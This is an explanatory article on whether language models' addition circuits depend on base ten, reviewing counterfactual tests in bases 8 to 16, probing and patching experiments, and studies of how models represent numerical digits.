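# Are the arithmetic circuits of language models tied to base ten?

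## Number bases and what "tied to base ten" can mean

A large language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, learns addition from its training text, where most sums are in base ten. Models add well in base ten but have often added badly in other bases. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took tasks that language models do well and changed one assumption, such as using base 9 instead of base 10, to create "counterfactual" tasks. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well in both bases, so a drop in accuracy suggests that its procedure is fitted to base ten.

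A drop in accuracy does not show which part of the procedure caused it, though. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks from their weights and internal activity, have found some of the mechanisms models use to add, and many of them look decimal. A mechanism can be decimal in several different senses, and in some of them the model could still add in base 8.

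### One sum in three bases

A numeral is a string of digits, and a number is the quantity it stands for. Each place in a numeral is worth a power of the base *b*, so a numeral with the two digits *t* and *u* stands for *t·b + u*. "25" is twenty-five in base 10, twenty-one in base 8 (2·8 + 5), and twenty-three in base 9. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, while base 11 needs an extra digit for ten, usually written A.

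The rule for adding is the same in every base. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, give the schoolroom method in general form. Let $n_j$ and $m_j$ be the digits in place *j*, counting from the right, and let $c_j$ be the carry that comes into that place, with $c_1 = 0$. Then the digit to write down and the carry to pass on are

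$$s_j = (n_j + m_j + c_j) \bmod b, \qquad c_{j+1} = 1 \text{ if } n_j + m_j + c_j \geq b, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here *n* mod *T*, the residue of *n*, is the remainder after dividing *n* by *T*.

In the sum 25+16, the units digits 5 and 6 make eleven, whatever the base. In base 10, carrying 1 removes ten from that and leaves 1. In base 9 the carry removes nine and leaves 2, and in base 8 it removes eight and leaves 3. The next digit is 2+1+1 = 4 in all three bases, so the answers are written 41, 42 and 43.

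| Base | "25" stands for | "16" stands for | Their sum, as a number | Units digit | Carry | Answer as a numeral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | twenty-five | sixteen | forty-one | 11 mod 10 = 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 9 | twenty-three | fifteen | thirty-eight | 11 mod 9 = 2 | 1 | 42 |
| 8 | twenty-one | fourteen | thirty-five | 11 mod 8 = 3 | 1 | 43 |

Some sums have the same answer in base 10 and in another base. For example, 60+16 is 76 in both base 8 and base 10, because the digits in each column add up to less than eight. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only sums whose answer in the other base differs from the base-10 answer.

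The last digit of a number in base *b* is its residue mod *b*, and the choice of base matters most for residues. Because 2 and 5 divide 10, *n* mod 10 determines *n* mod 2 and *n* mod 5. It does not determine *n* mod 8. For example, 21 and 31 both end in 1 in decimal, but they leave remainders of 5 and 7 when divided by 8. The last decimal digit determines only whether *n* mod 8 is odd or even, and it gives no information about *n* mod 9. In principle, *n* mod 100 is more useful, since for sums below 100 it equals *n* and so determines every other residue, but the model still has to compute the residue it needs.

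### The parts of a transformer that matter for a sum

The transformer is the standard design for language models and, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), underlies OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Before the network processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or pieces of numerals. Where the tokenizer splits a numeral matters a good deal for arithmetic. The tokenizer of Llama-3, a family of models from Meta, has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues note in *Convergent Evolution* (2026). The model therefore receives "25" as one symbol, with nothing in it to mark a 2 and a 5. Other tokenizers give each digit its own token.

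For every token the model keeps a running vector, which starts out as the token's embedding (the vector the model has learned for that token) and changes from layer to layer. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

that is, the old vector plus a contribution from the attention heads plus a contribution from the feed-forward part. This running vector is the residual stream. An attention head fetches information from the streams at the current and earlier tokens and adds some of it to the current one. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has a pattern it responds to and a vector it adds to the stream when it does. Components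 have no other way to pass anything on: *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the unique channel between them.

Given the prompt "25+16=", the model has to predict the answer at the "=" sign, using only what is in the residual stream at that position. Attention heads must therefore bring over the operands, or some combination of them, and by the last layer the stream must hold enough information to favour "41" over every other token.

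### What a probe, a patch and an ablation can prove

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some quantity out of a model's activations. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) used probes on two open models to recover all the base-10 digits of a number about nine times in ten, but did far worse with the digits of other bases. A result like this shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it.

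To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, say "25+16=" and "25+13=", and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the model now answers 41 instead of 38, the copied activations carry information that determines the answer. The direction of copying affects what the test shows. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Its toy example is a small circuit that recognises the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring a single late neuron brings the behaviour back, because the rest of the circuit acts through that neuron. Corrupting the neuron,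 an earlier attention head, or the word embeddings breaks the behaviour, so a researcher who only tested restoration would identify the neuron but miss the other components.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and checking what the model can no longer do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the usual replacements: zeros, an average, random values, or the component's output on another prompt. Zeros are the crudest option. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that they put the network into states outside its normal range, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state rather than the missing component.

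Two cautions apply to the patching results on arithmetic. First, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often report a successful patch as having found *the* mechanism, when it shows only that changing this component is sufficient to change the output. Other pathways might have the same effect. Second, a patch that replaces only a few directions within an activation can change the answer without locating the feature the model uses. Such a patch is supposed to work because the direction both varies with the quantity in question and drives the output, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

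### Four claims under one phrase

With these tools in hand, "the model's arithmetic is tied to base ten" comes apart into four claims:

- Representation: the model encodes numbers by their decimal digits, or by features that repeat with decimal periods such as 2, 5 and 10.
- Computation: the model works out sums with those features.
- Reuse: the model applies the same machinery to tasks that are not decimal, such as counting months or adding in base 8.
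- Exclusivity: the model cannot add in any other way.

It is tempting to slide from each of these to the next, and none of the steps is safe.

Decimal patterns can appear where no arithmetic is being done. Fu and colleagues found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in almost every system they examined, including the raw frequencies with which numbers occur in a body of text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent kind of network) on identical text. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer's, yet a linear probe could read *n* mod 10 from them no better than chance. So a network's embeddings can show a decimal pattern even when they don't contain the residue in any simple usable form.

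The shape of a representation is weak evidence about the algorithm, because a model may not use even a clean and readable structure in its computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model arranges the months in a circle, but they found by patching that it doesn't get the answer by moving round the circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, in base ten, and only afterwards turns 14 into February. This case favours decimal machinery, but the caution about inferring an algorithm from a shape applies generally.

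A model could also compute ordinary sums in decimal but use separate mechanisms for other kinds of task. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified circuits for single digit positions in ordinary arithmetic and confirmed by intervention that they contribute to the answers. This supports the computation claim but does not show what the same models do when prompted to use base 8. Feucht and colleagues note that small transformers trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock) develop their own periodic features for it, so a language model could have had a period-12 mechanism for months alongside a decimal one for sums. They ruled this out for Llama-3.1-8B by showing that activations copied from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Months are also an easier case than base 8, because August is always the eighth month, whereas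 in base 8 the model must treat the familiar numeral "25" as twenty-one.

The evidence is weakest for the step from reuse to exclusivity. A successful patch shows that one route works, but it doesn't rule out others. Feucht and colleagues had to scale the decimal features up tenfold to steer the model's answers, which they take as a hint that the features alone may not override everything that happens later in the network.

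Exclusivity, the claim that a model cannot do arithmetic in other bases, also needs a defined scope before anyone can test it. One question is whether the model must answer in a single pass through the layers or may write out its working. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 worked examples that go through a base-11 sum one place at a time, and a model that follows them only ever has to add small numbers. Another is whether the claim covers one particular set of weights or any network of this kind. Dawes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks from scratch in bases 3, 4 and 5 on three-digit numbers, tested them on six-digit numbers as well, and report that even simple networks can generalise in this way given the right input format and carry rule. Those networks are not language models and had no earlier training in decimal, but they show that nothing about neural networks as such favours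 base ten.

The four claims also cannot be ranked perfectly from weakest to strongest. A model that answered 41 to 25+16 in every base would fit the exclusivity claim very well, but its decimal machinery would not help it in other bases.

### Three routes from decimal machinery to 43

Even if a model adds with base-ten circuits, it can get the correct answer to 25+16 in base 8, which is 43, in at least three ways.

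A model can add in base eight by converting the operands to decimal, adding, and converting back. "25" becomes 2·8 + 5 = 21 and "16" becomes 1·8 + 6 = 14. Their decimal sum is 35. Since 35 = 4·8 + 3, the answer is 43. For two-digit numerals, converting to decimal means subtracting twice the left digit (25 − 4 = 21, 16 − 2 = 14), and converting back means adding twice the number of whole eights (35 + 8 = 43). Only these conversions are added to ordinary decimal addition. The months task can be done the same way, with August converted to 8 and a sum of 14 converted back to February. Wu and colleagues compare this to a musician who needs a note of a melody in an unusual key and may recall it in the usual key, then transpose. They concede that a model using this method might do worse simply because two steps are harder than one, and add that needing the extra step would itself be a sign of dependence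 on the usual key.

The model can add digit by digit with a new carry threshold. 5+6 = 11, which is at least 8, so the model writes 11 − 8 = 3 and carries 1; then 2+1+1 = 4. Only the threshold and the amount subtracted have changed, from ten to eight, and no place adds up to more than 7+7+1 = 15. People add on paper in the same way, and the base-11 examples just mentioned show the same steps. For 25+68, the steps are to add 5+8 (thirteen, which is "12" in base 11), write 2, carry 1, and finish with 92.

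The digit-by-digit method is harder without written working because a language model writes from left to right. It must write the 4 in "43" before the 3, or both at once if "43" is a single token, so it needs the carry before it writes the 4. Dawes and colleagues call the usual left-to-right format extremely difficult to learn, and they avoided it by feeding their networks one place at a time from the right. If the tokenizer makes "25" a single token, the model must also recover the digits before it can add them.

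A model can also add base-8 numbers as if they were in base ten and then correct the result. For 25+16, decimal addition gives 41, and adding 2 to the units digit gives the base-8 answer, 43. The 2 is needed because a decimal carry removes ten from the units place, while a base-8 carry removes only eight. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) propose this method in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* as one possible algorithm for base-8 addition in the models they studied. Some sums, such as 60+16, need no correction, and others need a change in both digits, so the model has to determine when to correct and by how much.

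Wu and colleagues treat a change of base as a change to the task itself, unlike superficial changes that a model could undo by a simple substitution before solving the familiar version. Conversion and correction blur this distinction because both go through the familiar version, base-ten arithmetic. But unlike a simple substitution, they require extra arithmetic, which a model may or may not be able to do.

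All three routes end at 43, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The intermediate numbers differ, however. A model that converts should at some point have thirty-five in its residual stream, and a model that corrects should have forty-one. A model that works digit by digit needs only the eleven from the units place and a carry, not a complete decimal sum. Feucht and colleagues revealed a hidden 14 by patching "six months after August" into ordinary addition prompts, and the same experiment with a base-8 prompt could in principle reveal a 35 or a 41.

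## What happens when models add in other bases

Before anyone looked for hidden numbers inside a model, the suspicion that models add in decimal rested only on their accuracy, mostly in one experiment. Wu and colleagues gave two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16 to four closed models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. They also tried open models, but these followed instructions so poorly that their output often contained no usable answer.

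### The experiment of 2023

For each base the researchers drew 1,000 sums at random. The prompt addressed the model as a mathematician, named the base and its digits, and asked for the sum, with the result in a box at the end. A second version added the words "Let's think step by step", a common way to get a model to write out its working. The sampling temperature was zero, which means that the model always picks the continuation it rates most likely. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

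| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | no | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | yes | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
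| PaLM-2 | no | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| PaLM-2 | yes | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-4 made no mistakes in base 10 but got fewer than one in four sums right in base 9. Without the step-by-step prompt, the other three models were almost as accurate in base 10, but none of them got even a third of the sums right in any other base.

Wu and colleagues removed every sum whose answer is the same in base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in decimal would score zero in the other bases. Claude came very close to that in base 9, with two correct answers out of 1,000. But a model that tried to use base 9 and got almost every sum wrong would score about the same. If a model answers 41 to 25+16 in base 8, it has probably added in decimal without converting the result, while an answer of 33 or 42 would point to some other fault. The paper doesn't report how many of the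 wrong answers were the base-10 answer, so its accuracy figures can't be used to separate these cases.

The step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 11 to 18 points in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered it by 22 points in base 8. Claude and PaLM-2 lost most of their accuracy in bases 8 and 16, and PaLM-2 also got worse at ordinary addition. Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the declines. The request for careful thought may lead a model to treat the problem as hard and overthink it. Or the model may have memorised answers without being able to derive them, so it makes more errors when it has to spell out a derivation.

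In the rows without the step-by-step prompt, models could still write some working before answering, because the shorter prompt only told them to end their response with the result. These rows therefore don't strictly test what each model can do in a single pass. GPT-4's 82.3% in base 8 is impressive for a supposedly decimal adder, but the score doesn't show how much of the computation happened inside the network rather than in written steps.

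### Worked examples and longer numbers

Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 up to sixteen of their column-by-column worked examples before each question. In a separate test, they used longer numbers without examples. All figures below come from runs with the step-by-step prompt.

| Base | 2 digits, no examples | 2 digits, 1 example | 2 digits, 4 examples | 2 digits, 16 examples | 3 digits, no examples | 4 digits, no examples |
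|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 56.8 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 88.4 | 32.2 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 68.4 | 86.9 | 24.2 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 88.7 | 33.2 | 9.1 |

A single example in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60% to 97%. The example didn't change the model's weights, so GPT-4 already had the abilities that base 8 addition requires and mostly lacked a reliable method. This is evidence against the exclusivity claim, at least when the model is allowed to write out its working. It is weaker evidence about the circuits, because the column method breaks the sum into steps like "5+8 in base 11", and a model could do each step by adding in decimal and subtracting eleven.

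In bases 11 and 16, a single example made performance much worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letters used as digits are the cause, since these are the two tested bases that need digits beyond 9. The base-11 example they print, 25+68 = 92, contains no letters, so it doesn't show the model how to write a column sum of ten.

They also conclude that the gains level off towards sixteen examples and that more examples would probably not close the gap. This looks right for base 9, where accuracy rose by less than three points between eight and sixteen examples. But in base 11 it rose by seven points, from 79.6% to 86.9%, which does not look like levelling off.

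### Common bases and rare ones

Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that models do better in bases they have had more exposure to. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Closeness to ten seems to matter less, or not at all, since 9 and 11 are the closest to ten and had the worst results. The exposure explanation also fits earlier work by Razeghi and others, which Wu and colleagues cite, in which models did better at arithmetic with numbers that occur more often in their training text.

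The pattern holds in nearly every row of the first table. One exception is Claude with the step-by-step prompt, which scores 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11. A more serious exception is that GPT-4 scores 35 points higher in base 16 than in base 9 on two-digit numbers, but only one point higher on three-digit numbers and lower on four-digit numbers. If familiarity with base 16 meant a general skill at adding in it, the lead should not vanish so quickly. Familiarity with short hexadecimal numerals would explain the results better, or perhaps numerals with more letters cause more trouble.

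The choice of bases also confounds frequency with parity. The two common bases, 8 and 16, are both powers of two, and the two rare ones are both odd. In any even base, including ten, the last digit shows whether a number is odd or even, so a model with decimal features might do better in bases 8 and 16 for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Separating the two explanations would require testing a rare even base such as 14.

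Wu and colleagues find a further sign of memorisation in the longer sums, where accuracy declined slowly with length in base 10 but collapsed in the other bases. Some of that collapse is expected, because each extra column adds another chance of error. If each column has the same independent chance of being right, accuracy on four-digit sums should be the square of accuracy on two-digit sums. For base 9 this predicts 0.386² ≈ 15%, and GPT-4 scored 14.6%. For base 10 it predicts 96%, but GPT-4 scored only 83.4%, so by this measure its accuracy deteriorated more in base 10 than in base 9. Bases 11 and 16 fell far below the prediction, and base 8 somewhat below. There are also 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for a model to have memorised most of the sums, so GPT-4 must have had some procedure for adding them in base 10.

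Even where a model is better at base 8 because it has seen more base-8 text, its arithmetic circuits could still be decimal. The model might have memorised sums from that text, learned to convert into decimal more quickly, or developed separate circuits for base 8.

### Harder sums and misread instructions

The extra difficulty of other bases doesn't explain why models do worse in them than in base ten. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 run to slightly more digits on average, but both effects are too small to account for the results. They would also make base 16, with six extra digits, harder than base 11, and base 8, with even longer sums, harder than base 9, yet the models did better in bases 8 and 16.

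How the researchers filtered the sums matters more. In bases 8 and 9, a sum has the same answer as in base 10 exactly when no column carries, so the filter left only sums with at least one carry. The base-10 set had no such filter. If the operands were spread evenly over the two-digit numbers, about a quarter of the base-10 sums had no carry, and about 60% of the answers had three digits, against roughly 80% in base 9. The comparison therefore favours base 10. But GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, including about 750 with a carry, so carrying in itself can't have caused its errors in base 9.

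The models may also not have understood the instruction. To check, the researchers asked each model which number comes after a given one, such as 11A in base 11. For each base, they used 100 numbers ending in the highest digit, which require a carry, and 100 ending in 0, which don't.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
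| GPT-3.5 | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude 1.3 | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

The baseline for these scores is 50%, not zero, because a model that ignored the base and counted in decimal would still get every number ending in 0 right. Claude in bases 9 and 11 and PaLM-2 in bases 8 and 9 score at about that level or below it. They may never have been working in those bases, so we can learn little from their failures at addition there.

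GPT-4, by contrast, answered 180 of the 200 successor questions correctly in base 9, so it must have rolled over correctly in at least 80 of 100 cases, but it got only 23.4% of the sums right. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, scoring 96.5% on successors in base 8 and 8.3% on addition. Not knowing that 20 follows 17 in base 8 therefore doesn't explain its addition errors.

The successor test shows that the model registered the instruction, but not that it could apply the base to two numbers at once, which goes beyond counting. The test's prompt included an instruction to count through the few preceding numbers and continue the sequence, which is much more help than the addition prompt gave. A model could also have learned the order of octal numerals from lists in its training text without ever using the carry rule.

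### A weakness somewhere else

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) object to this kind of argument in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Their case concerns letter analogies rather than number bases. Other researchers had given GPT-3 and GPT-4 analogy puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. In these puzzles, the model sees one string of letters change into another, say by replacing the last letter with the next one in that alphabet, and has to make the same change to a new string. The models did worse than with the normal alphabet, and the researchers took this as a sign that their skill at analogies depended on similarity to the training data.

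Webb and colleagues point out that a shuffled alphabet also forces the model to count. To find a letter's successor, it must first work out the letter's position in the list, and language models are known to count badly. So they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code only to look up positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from that of human participants. Without code it did significantly worse. They conclude that the model was weak at counting but that its ability to see analogies was intact.

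The same could be true of base 9. Counting is probably not the cause, given GPT-4's successor scores, but the model might have trouble extracting the digits of "25" when it is a single token, or subtracting nine where it would normally subtract ten. If GPT-4 has the general ability to add but fails at one of these steps, its low score would understate that ability, which is the problem Webb and colleagues describe.

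Webb and colleagues' remedy doesn't carry over to addition in other bases. In the analogy puzzles, code could do the counting while the model worked out the analogy. In base-8 addition, a line of Python can read the numerals, add them and print the answer in base 8, which leaves the model nothing to do. The nearest substitute is the worked examples, which show the model a method but leave it to add the columns. By that test, Webb and colleagues would be nearly right about base 8, where one example removed most of the errors, and partly right about the other three bases, where GPT-4 still got about one sum in eight wrong after sixteen examples.

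More importantly, the objection concerns whether GPT-4 has a general ability to add, which is what Wu and colleagues wanted to know, rather than whether its circuits are decimal. An auxiliary weakness could explain why a model with that general ability still fails in other bases. But if the weakness is that the model adds "25" and "16" as whole decimal quantities and has trouble getting at the digits, then its machinery for addition is still tied to base ten.

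### Results since 2023

The four models in these tables are long out of date. Later models have done much better, but the newer studies mostly test something other than plain addition.

In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on the two-digit sums without telling them the base. Each model saw ten solved sums in base 7, 8 or 9, all with a carry, and had to write the rule as a Python function. The researchers then ran the function on ten new sums and counted the task as solved only if all ten answers were right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved none of the tasks when they had to write the function straight away. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 solved 83.5% in base 7, 96% in base 8 and 81.5% in base 9, while GPT-4o solved 3%, 22% and 3%.

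In this task, Python does the adding and the model has to discover the base. To do that, the model must try one base after another on the examples, which is hard without writing anything down. The increase from zero without reasoning to 96% with it therefore shows that written reasoning matters a great deal for finding the rule, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model could have applied a rule it had been told.

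Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o repeatedly mistook sums in base 7 and base 9 for "base-8" sums, or for decimal sums with a constant added. The first mistake again seems to reflect exposure, since base 8 is more common than base 7 or base 9. In the second, GPT-4o had found part of a correction rule but missed the general one. When only the units column carries, the base-9 answer is always the decimal answer plus 1 (42 instead of 41 for 25+16), and the base-7 answer is the decimal answer plus 3. Adding the same constant no longer works once the tens column carries as well.

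In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) report results that suggest models can handle other bases. They tested models on small puzzles about unknown numeral systems in every base from 4 to 19 except ten. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, solved all of them. GPT-4 missed two, in bases 12 and 16, when the unknown digits were the letters A to D, but it solved every puzzle when random tokens replaced the letters.

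However, the puzzles can be solved without identifying the base or adding in it. Bhattacharya and colleagues give this template: A B = 51, A C = 57, D B = 41, so what is D C? The numbers on the right are decimal, and changing B to C adds 6, so the answer is 47 in any base. GPT-3.5's results support this reading. It solved the puzzles for bases 7, 9, 11 and 18 in both versions but failed base 8 in both, which would be strange if the puzzles tested familiarity with bases, but not if the base plays no part in the solution. The perfect scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini therefore show that these models are good at decimal differences.

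Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* They gave eight open reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS families addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits, and let each model try every problem 32 times. They were mainly interested in repeated attempts, and found that models with similar accuracy on the first try can differ greatly in how many problems they solve at least once.

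That finding bears on the older results too. If a model solves a given problem with probability $a$ on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - a)^K.$$

A model with $a = 0.5$ on every problem has a sound method but often slips, and it will solve practically all the problems at least once in 32 tries. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest also scores 50% on the first try, but more tries don't raise its score, because its method doesn't cover some kinds of sum, such as those where two columns carry. Wu and colleagues took one answer per sum at temperature zero, so GPT-4's 60.2% in base 8 could come from either kind of model. The second kind would be much more interesting for the question of whether a decimal procedure lies underneath.

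A model's written reasoning shows which route it takes, at least on paper. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) gives an example from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. Asked for 6·7 in base 8, it computes 42 in base ten and converts that to 52. This is the conversion route, though it is a single example and involves multiplication rather than addition.

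The model's written method may come from the solutions it saw in training, so such an example doesn't show that its circuits can only work that way. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained models on school mathematics problems with half of the solutions in prose and half in Python. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the models became increasingly certain which kind to use for each new problem, but their preferences stayed balanced when each problem came with both kinds. Base-8 arithmetic can similarly be done by converting to base ten or by working in columns in base 8, and a model trained mostly on solutions that convert may well convert even if it could work in columns.

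None of these studies shows whether the gap persists in recent models when they write out no working, which is the question that matters most for the circuits. Wu and colleagues' shorter prompt permitted working, Li and colleagues asked for a program, and reasoning models write at length by design. A clean test would name the base, let the model write only the answer, and record which wrong answers it gives. Ye, Jia and Ren's analysis of errors in base-8 addition by Gemma-2, an open model from Google, comes closer to this than any of the accuracy studies.

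## How models represent numbers: decimal digits and repeating features

Accuracy scores don't show what a model does with a numeral after reading it, so researchers have looked for numbers in its activations. Before it adds anything, the model could store "25" as a position on a number line, which doesn't depend on a base. It could instead store the digits 2 and 5, or it could store both the position and the digits.

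### Errors that fall on single digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Amit Levy and Mor Geva first examined the mistakes models make in ordinary decimal addition. They gave Llama 3 8B a set of 5,000 sums, each with seven numbers and a total below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made the same kind of error in sums of fifteen numbers.

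If a model kept its running total as a position on a number line, noise would shift the answer slightly, so small errors would be more common than large ones. Llama 3 writes any answer below 1,000 as a single token, so its errors on those answers can't come from writing out the digits one by one.

Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It answered correctly for 94% of the pairs that differ in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If the model compared numbers by their positions on a number line, it should do best on pairs that differ in the hundreds, since those are farthest apart, but it did worst on them.

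These errors suggest that digits matter somewhere, but they don't show where. A model could store whole quantities and split them into digits only when it adds.

### Reading a digit off a circle

To look at storage directly, Levy and Geva fed the numbers up to 2,000 to Llama 3 8B and to Mistral 7B, an open model whose tokenizer gives every digit its own token. They recorded the residual stream at each number's last token. For every base *b* and every digit place, they then trained a probe that maps this vector to a point in a plane. The target for a digit *t* was

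$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right).$$

In base 10, this places the ten digits 36 degrees apart around a circle, with 9 next to 0. To read a digit from a new number, one applies the probe, measures the angle of the resulting point and divides it by the angle between neighbouring digits. For example, an angle of 252 degrees in base 10 means 7.

They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. They counted a number as correct only if every digit was correct. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for some of the bases they tried, averaged over layers from the third onwards.

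| | Base 2 | Base 5 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits needed for numbers up to 2,000 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 67 | 6 | 7 | 91 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 72 | 5 | 8 | 92 | 12 |

Base 10 can be compared fairly with bases 8, 9 and 11 because all four need the same number of digits, and base 10 scores far higher than the other three. The low score for base 2 may understate how much information a probe can read, because a probe that reads each of the eleven binary digits correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, gets all eleven right only about 17% of the time. Base 5 is the only other base with a high score, and it is closely related to base 10, since the last decimal digit of *n* determines *n* mod 5, which is the last base-5 digit.

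Mistral receives numerals one digit at a time, so finding digits in its activations is unsurprising. Llama 3 is more interesting because it receives "375" as a single token. Its digit features also reflect more than spelling, since the same probes, trained only on numerals, could decode the words from "zero" to "fifty" with up to 68.6% accuracy. English number words are themselves decimal, however. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports clusters of digits and a circular layout, which become clearer in deeper layers.

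### Flipping a digit

Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 uses these circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the part of the layer 3 vector that lies in the plane for one digit. Flipping moves the digit to the opposite point on its circle, five steps away, so flipping the tens digit should turn 7 into 2 and change the answer from 375 to 325.

The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases when the hundreds digit was changed, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers came close, for example with the changed digit off by one. Replacing the number at random would give the intended number 0.1% of the time, and shifting the activations along a single direction for the number's size did so in less than 1% of cases.

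So the digit circles affect the answer, but most flips failed to produce the intended number. The researchers also had to enlarge the flipped part nineteenfold, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may also represent the number in a second form, or may have passed some information on before layer 3. Adding zero only requires the model to copy a number, so the experiment gives little evidence about how it adds.

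### Size, and waves of many periods

Zhu, Dai and Sui, by contrast, report in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2025) that models encode a number's value along a line, and that simple vector additions can change the output accordingly. If models represented numbers only in this way, the representation would have no base.

The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Levy and Geva point out that linear probes give estimates that correlate strongly with a number's true value but are rarely exact. A model may represent both a number's rough size, which doesn't depend on the base, and its exact decimal digits.

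Later work has superseded Levy and Geva's conclusion that probes can recover the digits but not the number as a whole. They tried to read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions. Neighbouring positions are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise gives a wrong answer. Several circles with different periods work much better, just as a clock is easier to read with a minute hand as well as an hour hand. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues used this idea in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025). Their probe, which combines sine waves of many periods, decoded the number embeddings of several open models almost perfectly.

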